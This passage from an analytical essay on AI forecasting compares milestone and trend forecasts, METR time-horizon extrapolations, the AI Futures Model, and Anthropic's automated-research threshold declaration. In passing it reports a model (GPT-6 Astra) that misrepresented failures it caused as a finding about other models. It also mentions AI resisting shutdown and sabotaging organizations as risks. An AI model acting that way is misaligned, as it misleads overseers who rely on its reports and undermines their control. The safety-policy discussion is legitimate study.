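Individual forecasters show the same split. Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for revenue. General optimism or pessimism about AI can't explain both errors.

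*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found a different pattern in an older tournament. It examined 69 resolved questions from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. Across all the numeric questions taken together, the forecasts were neither too fast nor too slow, but this hid errors in opposite directions. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of new research papers. Economic forecasts were slightly too high, though the error was small enough to be due to chance.

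Prieto's economic questions covered things like the stock-market value of technology companies. Even "economic impact" is too broad a subject to have one typical error, since the revenue forecasts for 2025 were far too low.

Metaculus reported in 2023 that its forecasters did better on numeric AI questions than on yes/no ones. Its analysis covered 88 numeric and 64 yes/no questions, far more than any of the other comparisons. But it used the continuous ranked probability score for the numeric questions and the Brier score, which averaged 0.207, for the yes/no questions, so the reported difference partly reflects the different scoring rules.

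Logarithmic scores have the same problem. They compare the probability a forecaster gave to the result with the probability it would have had by chance. On a yes/no question, chance is 50%, so a forecaster who is certain and right gives the result only twice that probability. On a numeric question with a wide range of possible answers, a good forecaster can easily give the region around the result ten times the probability that a flat distribution would. In an earlier Metaculus tournament, Prieto found average log scores of 1.77 on 11 numeric questions and 0.25 on 23 yes/no questions. Much of that gap could come from the ceiling on yes/no scores.

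AI 2027's milestone predictions seem to have held up better than its metric forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) raised their estimate of progress on the scenario's metrics from 65% to about 75% of the predicted pace, based on preliminary data from July 2026. The metrics were still behind most of the qualitative predictions, but those had no resolution criteria, so they are easier to judge correct.

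Forecasts can also differ more between groups than between milestone questions and trend metrics. In the winter of 2024–25, AI Digest's respondents gave a median forecast of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025. Todd forecast 32% on the same metric for the end of 2026, and was still more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel, which had several more months of evidence than AI Digest's respondents. Those respondents found the survey through their interest in AI and mostly expected rapid progress, so their good results on benchmarks may reflect who took the survey.

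But within that group, people who expected transformative AI soon were no more accurate than the others. Epoch AI compared respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group forecast the benchmarks slightly better, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. In the 2022 tournament, there was also no reliable link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A good record of forecasting benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about the dangers.

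The other main limit is the small number of questions. The AI Digest comparison uses five benchmarks and three settled risk questions, and the 2022 tournament uses three benchmarks and one milestone. Surveying 421 people makes the median forecast more precise, but it doesn't add outcomes to check the forecast against. The errors are also correlated, because one strong model can raise the risk levels and the scores on several benchmarks. If the correlation between each pair were 0.5, the three risk questions would provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones.

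Questions about trend metrics can also be annulled, although the only question AI Digest couldn't settle in the 2025 survey was the milestone question about persuasion. In *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, Metaculus asked forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks before September 2026. It annulled the part about FrontierMath's Tier 4 and settled the other three.

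### An experiment that would separate them

The evidence lacks a randomized comparison that keeps the subject the same and changes only the form of the question. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* shows how to write one of the two forms. Forecasters gave the probability that the score would pass a threshold, and the question resolved no. In the experiment, a random half of the forecasters would answer that question, and the other half would give a full distribution for the best score on the same date.

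Each distribution implies a probability that the score will pass 85%, so organizers could compute Brier scores for both groups on the same event. They would have to set the threshold before anyone answered, because one chosen afterwards could favor either group. Organizers could also ask a third group to name the year in which the score will pass 85%, to test whether the inconsistency in LEAP's time-horizon answers is common.

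The organizers would then repeat this for many subjects, including benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and official risk levels. If form matters, forecasts on one version should be more accurate across most subjects. If subject matters more, accuracy on both versions should be high for some subjects and low for others. Each forecaster would get a mixture of forms, so that one unusually skilled group couldn't determine the result.

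A small advantage would take many questions to detect. Suppose the difference in Brier score between the two forms averages 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about (2.8 × 0.2/0.05)² ≈ 125 independent questions. The 2025 survey had 11. Pairing helps because an unexpectedly strong model affects both versions of a question, so most of the shared error disappears when organizers subtract one score from the other. Running the experiment over several years would help reduce what remains.

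AI forecasters could make a first attempt at this comparison inexpensive. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions, and that researchers still need to learn how well this carries over to other types. An AI can answer the numeric version in one session and the yes/no version in another, with no memory of its first answer, which a person can't do. The results might not hold for people, since the form of a question may affect them differently.

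Even a large experiment could compare milestone questions with trend metrics only for milestones based on a measurable quantity, such as revenue or a benchmark score. There is no agreed scale for an AI's ability to resist being shut down, so a milestone question about it has no numeric version to compare it with.

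## Can a trend date a dangerous capability?

To turn a trend into a date, a forecaster needs the metric's current value, its growth rate and the level at which the dangerous capability arrives. Researchers can measure the first two, but forecasters have to choose the third because nobody can measure it in advance, and their choice can move the date by years.

### From a curve to a date

In November 2026 the best models had a 50% time horizon of about a work week, or 40 hours. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI could automate most AI research once its horizon reaches a work month (167 hours). The horizon would then have to double log₂(167/40) ≈ 2.1 times. If the forecaster thinks it would take a work year (2,000 hours), the answer is 5.6 doublings. With November's doubling time of 3.6 months and the original seven months, that gives four dates:

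| Horizon required | Doublings left | 3.6 months per doubling | 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 2.1 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | 5.6 | July 2028 | March 2030 |

The date depends most on the required level. Raising it from a work month to a work year delays the date by 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one. Using the slower rate instead of the faster one adds seven months if the level is a work month and 19 if it is a work year. An error in the current horizon matters least, because a true value of 20 hours would delay each date by only one doubling time. Even much more precise measurements by METR would therefore narrow the range of dates only a little.

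### The AI 2027 forecast and titotal's critique

A companion forecast to the AI 2027 scenario estimated when "superhuman coders" would arrive, based partly on METR's time horizons. The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticized the forecast at length in 2025.

One of titotal's main criticisms was of the forecast's growth curve. The forecast puts weight on a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling of the horizon takes less time than the one before. For example, if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, infinitely many doublings take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite in less than four years.

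On such a curve, the required level hardly affects the date. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, the curve in this example reaches a work year after 33 months and a thousand work years after 41. With a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, going from one work year to a thousand would take 45 months instead of eight.

titotal calculated that, with the authors' median settings, the horizon would eventually go from 1,000 work years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A new model's success rate on 10,000-year tasks might then double from 40% to 80% in that time. titotal asked what could cause this, since computing power, data and staff would hardly change in five weeks, and another part of the forecast already covered AI speeding up research. A person who took on a task that long would spend years learning along the way. For an AI, the equivalent would be training a new model, which takes longer than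 five weeks.

One argument for some kind of superexponential curve is that if AI will eventually be able to do tasks of any length, its horizon has to become infinite at some point, which never happens with a constant doubling time. But that argument doesn't show how quickly the doubling time should shrink, and the forecast depended heavily on this.

titotal also argued that many different curves would fit the few data points and that the authors' ranges were too narrow. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of the forecast's authors, paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland agreed that the number of settings chosen by judgment was a reason to distrust the forecast. But Lifland didn't think anyone could forecast AGI by relying only on simple extrapolation, and also apologized for a publicized graph that showed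 a simplified curve instead of the full model.

The critique is a good reason not to trust any particular date from that model. It is not evidence for a later date, because titotal thought nobody could forecast AI precisely enough to name a year. titotal recommended plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. One commenter replied that such plans should also cover superhuman coders arriving in 2027, since being unprepared for fast progress could be very harmful.

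### The Automated Coder

The group's next attempt, the AI Futures Model, forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The authors choose the time horizon such a system would need, and the model converts it into a required amount of "effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms.

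*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The update used METR's revised tasks and added new models. Both forecasters also shortened their estimate of the doubling time, Kokotajlo from 5.5 months to four and Lifland from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one.

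A simple extrapolation shows roughly how much each change matters. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes, which is 10.7 doublings short of one work year and 12.3 short of three work years. Cutting the required horizon from three work years to one brings the forecast date forward by about nine months at the old doubling time. The shorter doubling time then brings it forward by another 16 months. The cut in the required horizon, which was based on one author's impression of one model, therefore moved the date more than half as far as the change in the measured trend did.

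Even after both changes, the simple extrapolation gives September 2029, more than a year after Kokotajlo's median. The full model gives earlier dates because it allows for AI speeding up its own development and for doublings getting shorter.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that this method had serious weaknesses. They did not know which horizon corresponded to the Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon did. An AI might complete year-long projects with clear instructions and automatic tests but be unable to replace engineers who have to work out what to build. Researchers also disagreed strongly about how superexponential the trend should be, and the model's dates depended on this.

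### Coding uplift instead of horizons

Lifland and colleagues added two other ways to set the required level. One uses AI companies' revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, or how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it.

Their simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. They subtract one because an uplift of 1 means AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

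The required level is easier to estimate for uplift than for time horizons. The full AI Futures Model gives 32 instead of 20, which adds only three and a half months. However, the present value is harder to measure. METR had found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, which it considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part in the study. An April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4, and employees may overestimate how much AI helps them. The estimates lead to very different dates if everything else stays the same:

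| Uplift in August 2026 | Basis | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of METR's range | April 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of METR's range | May 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | May 2028 |
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |

The growth rate is also uncertain. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus one doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the model then in use, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because he deferred to researchers who thought growth was slower.

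The horizon, uplift and revenue methods gave similar dates, which the authors found somewhat encouraging. But the same people chose the settings for all three, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from three independent groups. Their overall forecasts for the Automated Coder, which assume that companies go as fast as they technically can, still differed greatly:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
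|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The medians alone don't show most of the disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland. Although they use the same model and have seen the same evidence, their forecasts are about two years apart at the median and 40 years apart at the 90th percentile.

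### The November revision

Less than three months later, the group brought its dates forward again because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI itself had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which gave the fastest progress.

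They then applied several methods to a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
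| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

None of the four simple extrapolations uses METR's time horizon, the basis of the group's April forecasts. The extrapolations rely mostly on evidence about one company, so an error in that evidence could shift several of the dates together. A speed-up near the low end of METR's range would have been much less surprising.

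The February 2027 date is the least reliable of the five, because it comes from a small, unusual set of simulations using a model that had just made a badly wrong prediction. Adding the requirement of a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026 moved the date later. The paper gives several possible reasons for the model's error but reaches no firm conclusion.

They all combined these methods with judgment and arrived at 2027 as the likely year for the superhuman AI researcher. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work by the end of that year. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

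### Does the metric track the capability?

A date from METR's trend is a useful warning about automated AI research only if progress on METR's tasks carries over to research. Research includes many decisions that no program can grade, such as which question to study next. Reinforcement learning is also harder to use when success is unclear or takes months to confirm. Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR's tasks are a poor basis for judging how fast AI is improving.

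In METR's November 2026 update, METR's staff found none of the AI evaluations that models designed useful, and models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. According to Newsroom America, METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal reports that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

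Even on the more favorable account, these ratings show that models improved but don't give a growth rate. Nobody knows how far "borderline" is from an evaluation that METR would use, or whether closing that gap would take more improvement than models made in the past year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

OpenAI's data on its own research work gives a much lower number to extrapolate. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. If the 50% horizon on OpenAI's research work is about three hours instead of 40, every date in the first table becomes later by 3.7 doublings, which is 13 months at the faster rate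 and 26 at the slower one.

Those delays assume that performance on real work is improving as fast as performance on METR's tasks. Naam found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from METR's data implied. Naam also used a capability index to extend METR's data, and estimated that the best model on September 1 had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal figures of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google.

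Naam discusses the objection that some of the gap may come from tasks no model could have completed. If more than a fifth of the tasks at every length were impossible, for example because a necessary file was missing, even a perfect model would never have an 80% horizon. The 46% success rate at two to four hours is less sensitive to this problem but still far below what METR's trend would suggest.

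In September, before publishing those figures, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two results are consistent, because an AI can do some tasks that take people days and still fail half of those that take a few hours. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but expects overall research progress to lag behind its measures of how much code researchers write and how many experiments they run.

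### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Graders scored the work against a list of the standards Epoch AI would expect an employee to meet. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task.

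Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led that round with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* why this doesn't mean the work was 65% automated. Models may have met the easier standards and missed the harder ones, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit for other models' output too low, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

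In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, and none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points in less than a month. Neither a linear nor a log-odds extrapolation from the two scores gives a sensible date for reaching 100%, because the first gets there before the end of the year and the second never does.

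The test has a clearer endpoint than METR's time horizon because Epoch AI can decide whether it would accept the work. The test also showed that Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart in one try, a milestone that an average score would miss. Epoch AI therefore dropped that task from the test and partly automated it. Removing tasks once models master them keeps the test difficult but makes the average understate progress. Because the test has so few tasks, all from one organization, its results are more useful for checking claims about automation than for forecasting it.

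Another Epoch AI test is closer to the capability that AI Futures wants to date. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a machine-learning technique as good as one from a recent paper the agents hadn't seen. In the paper's technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the performance gain from the human researchers' technique, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The test covered only one technique in one round, so it provides a starting value but no growth rate.

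### Capabilities with no trend to extend

AI could do at least part of the work in these tests. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) argued that this makes a large difference to forecasting. Extrapolation often works well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks that it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters tend to assume that future AI will be a better version of current AI.

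Erdil, then at Epoch AI, cited a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table didn't include programming, mathematics, image generation or reading comprehension, all of which were important by 2025. Someone could have correctly extended every trend in the table and still missed most of what happened.

Erdil sees the same weakness in an economic forecast by Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu started from estimates that language models could affect about 20% of US work by wages, and that automating 23% of that work would be worth the cost. Costs would then fall by about 15% on 4.6% of work, which by Erdil's reconstruction raises productivity by about 0.8% over ten years. Erdil considered this reasonable for improved language models, but not for systems that can do kinds of work AI could not do when Acemoglu made the estimate.

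A test on which every model fails gives very little information about the starting point. Suppose a model fails all 100 attempts at a task. This would happen about 5% of the time if its true success rate were 3%, and almost always if the rate were one in a million. Those rates are −3.5 and −13.8 in log-odds. At the pace of about 0.3 a month seen on FrontierMath, the gap between them is almost three years of progress.

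For such tasks, Erdil proposed reasoning from the human brain, which shows that a system with its resources can do them. AI developers can already match Erdil's estimates of the brain's computing power and, for most tasks, the amount of data a person learns from. They lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Erdil assumed that finding one could take anywhere from 10³⁰ operations, which developers might already have used, to 10⁴⁵, an upper limit for evolution, with each power of ten equally likely.

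If developers' total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of those 15 powers of ten. That gives a 20% chance of finding a good enough algorithm, which Erdil halved to 10% to allow for errors in the model. Erdil thought the true probability was significantly higher, because developers can use more computing power to make up for a worse algorithm.

This method doesn't need a trend in AI's abilities, but it depends just as much on a level that nobody can measure. Lowering the upper limit from 10⁴⁵ to 10⁴⁰ would raise the 20% to 30%. The method also forecasts human-level AI as a whole, so it would be of little use to a government that wants to know when AI could help an amateur make a pathogen, which might happen long before AI matches people at everything.

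### Can a general index give warning?

One reply to Erdil is that general capability indices often predict new abilities. A model that can't yet do a task still has scores on other benchmarks, and if those rise steadily, an apparent jump on the task may correspond to an ordinary increase in general capability.

Ho and colleagues' backtest partly supports this, because the earlier trend in their index came close to predicting scores after reasoning models arrived. In mathematics, too, FrontierMath scores were rising quickly before AI solved famous open problems in 2026, so a related metric gave some warning of an ability that had no track record of its own.

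Other evidence suggests that an index can miss important differences. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 have about the same score on Epoch AI's capability index, but their scores on its staff's work differed by 17 points. Epoch AI also warned that the recent acceleration may not extend to tasks that are harder to check.

General measures can also give conflicting evidence about whether there has been a jump. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well models predict text, departs from its earlier trend, while Epoch AI's and METR's capability indices do not. As a possible explanation, METR hypothesized in December that models may differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs. Until researchers understand the discrepancy, forecasters could reach opposite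 conclusions depending on which measure they follow.

Even a perfectly smooth index would give only the current value and the growth rate. To predict when a new capability will appear, forecasters would also need to know the score at which it appears, and they usually learn this when the first model reaches that score. The score could then help predict when other developers will catch up, which would be useful for planning defenses but too late to warn of the capability's first appearance.

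## Who decides that a danger threshold has been crossed?

AI developers' safety policies attach safeguards to capability levels chosen in advance, so developers can't wait to learn from the first dangerous model which levels matter. Each danger threshold is in effect a milestone question that the developer both writes and settles. The developer describes a capability, judges whether its AI has it and, if so, is supposed to put certain safeguards in place. An ambiguous threshold can leave a company arguing about a definition while it trains its next model, which is more serious than the points forecasters lose over an ambiguous question on Metaculus.

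### Rules that the developer writes and applies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two are about chemical and biological weapons, one about AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and one about automated research. The lower weapons threshold covers AI that significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons capable of catastrophic damage. In response, Anthropic plans to keep filters that block dangerous answers, limit who is exempt from them, and protect its models from theft.

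Anthropic's policy has no real equivalent of resolution criteria. The company says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a threshold has been crossed. Its staff write a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an employee called the responsible scaling officer decide whether the report's assessment is good enough. The officer also rules on how to interpret the policy. The board sees the report after these two approve it, and has to give its own approval only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on comparisons with the risks from other companies' AI.

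Outside reviewers can criticize these judgments but can't overrule them. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated research. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but found that the report's evidence didn't establish this. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

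Crossing a threshold also has weaker consequences than it once did. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the policy Anthropic replaced in February 2026 would have required it to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be sure the AI would be safe. One executive argued that such promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the change, points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

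### A threshold defined on a trend

Anthropic can meet its automated-research threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which has two conditions in Anthropic's policy:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. The baseline is whichever is higher, the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI help in research or the fastest it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
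- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration. More staff or computing power alone wouldn't count.

Doubling the rate of progress is a milestone defined on a trend metric. It means making two years of baseline progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so their combined effect grows 9-fold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year.

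The definition doesn't name a metric. Anthropic uses AECI, its own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Whether progress on AECI has doubled depends on how the index spaces its units, which rests partly on assumptions. The policy also doesn't specify whether "AI progress" means progress in Anthropic's models or in everyone's.

Anthropic's current policy also sets no fixed dates for the baseline period, whereas an October 2024 version used the average pace from early 2018 to early 2024. As with METR's time horizons, the choice of period can determine whether progress seems to have doubled.

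Anthropic also has to decide how much of the acceleration to attribute to AI. "Plausible" is a low standard of evidence, while "substantial" could mean a quarter of the increase or nearly all of it. Because the policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects, the company can declare the threshold met before any measurement shows a doubling.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR could examine these choices with inside information. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports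 that METR saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves.

METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, compares Anthropic's pace in October 2026 with its pace between March 2024 and October 2025. It covers only well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The team based it partly on the index and partly on evidence that Anthropic redacted. On the index alone, the answer depends on how the analyst measures progress:

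| Analysis | Recent rate relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range under alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| One-time jump, followed by faster growth | 1.63 |

Brinsa explains that the confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores. The wider range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most of these fit the data about equally well. A threshold of exactly 2 is therefore much more precise than anyone's measurement of the ratio. If the errors are roughly symmetric in proportional terms, the confidence interval implies about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2, even taking the assumptions about task difficulty as given.

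According to Bot Mutiny, the figure for all developers is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. If the earlier scores were too low, they make the acceleration look larger than it was.

The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), where dprkay redrew METR's graph with different sets of models. A jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope, fit the data quite well. Anthropic's own figures from the spring are consistent with a jump. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the trend through earlier models, while the later but smaller Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it. A larger model can cause a one-time gain without research speeding up. However, Mowshowitz notes that a jump alone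 could explain the results of the public models but not those of the unreleased ones.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up at the current pace, but other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. If the rate doubled from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80% of the gain, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8. That is a substantial share of a doubling, but someone who thinks AI must double the rate by itself could still consider the condition unmet.

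The 80% is also a subjective estimate. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure, and one employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are redacted, so readers can't check the estimate against the staff's competing explanations.

Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, its responsible scaling officer, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. According to Brinsa, METR thought readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

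### "May imminently meet" or already met?

Before METR published its findings, Anthropic warned investors in a share prospectus that it amended on November 2 that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later, Cotra argued that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

Cotra applies METR's two main findings to the policy's two conditions. METR found that progress had been about twice as fast for a year, and that AI was probably the main reason it was still that fast. The policy requires only that AI's role be plausible, so METR's uncertainty about the 80% isn't a strong objection. The claim that the pace doubled is weaker, because METR's estimate on the index was slightly below 2 and METR may not have used the baseline that Anthropic's policy requires.

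Cotra also calculated how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. In Anthropic's example, if computing power still grows threefold a year, algorithms must improve 27-fold a year instead of threefold for the total to reach 81-fold. Since 27 is 3³, algorithms have to advance three times as fast. Cotra used a range of two to three times.

Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of labor times experiments. Tripling that rate without more computing power would take nine times as much labor, and doubling it would take four times as much. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raised the estimate to about tenfold.

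Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they were answering informal Slack polls with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The match shows that Cotra's account is possible but adds little evidence that progress has actually doubled.

The case for "imminently" comes mostly from Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the acceleration below a factor of 2 and attributed the 2025 speed-up mainly to causes other than AI. The private version was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low but still considered a true figure above 2 plausible.

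METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that models from July 15 posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might plausibly have crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward "not yet".

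Anthropic and Cotra could agree on nearly all the evidence and still disagree about whether the threshold has been crossed. Suppose the index rose by 15 points a year during the baseline period and by 29 points a year recently. The ratio is 1.93, so the rate of progress has almost doubled. But if Anthropic decided that a faster period, at 20 points a year, had involved little help from AI and had lasted long enough to count as the baseline, the ratio would fall to 1.45. This matters in practice because METR thinks much of the late-2025 acceleration had causes other than help from AI.

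On November 10, Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before, it had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and written in the system card that the model probably didn't meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, because the system card was about a single model while the later determination was about where the company's research is heading.

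The declaration resolves a question about what Anthropic would announce, but it doesn't establish that progress had doubled. Anthropic didn't identify the future models, say how much faster it expected progress to be, or give a date. It also redacted the forecasts that METR had seen. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed only those would have missed the decision.

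### What the declaration changed

Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development and systematic tests of its models' behavior. Some of this work was already under way. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters, almost three months ahead of schedule. Starting before the threshold was an advantage, because Anthropic couldn't have built such a system on the day it made the declaration.

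The plan doesn't include a pause, but on November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company that pauses releases may still use new models in its own research, and the danger behind the acceleration threshold comes from that use.

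It is less clear whether the declaration requires more outside review. Under Anthropic's policy, a heavily redacted risk report needs a full external review if it covers a "highly capable" model, one that crosses the automated-research threshold. But Anthropic declared that threshold met because of its expected pace, while maintaining that its newest model hadn't crossed it. On a literal reading of the policy, the declaration alone therefore doesn't trigger the review. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

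### OpenAI's "High" biological capability

OpenAI defines its main biological threshold qualitatively. A model has "High" capability if it can meaningfully help a novice (someone with basic relevant training) create a known biological or chemical threat. Before release, such a model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision after advice from an internal safety group.

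In June 2025, OpenAI warned that it expected its coming models to reach this level. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company had tested the model's knowledge of biology and its ability to solve laboratory problems, but acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It chose to treat the model as having crossed the High threshold anyway, and added monitoring and other safeguards.

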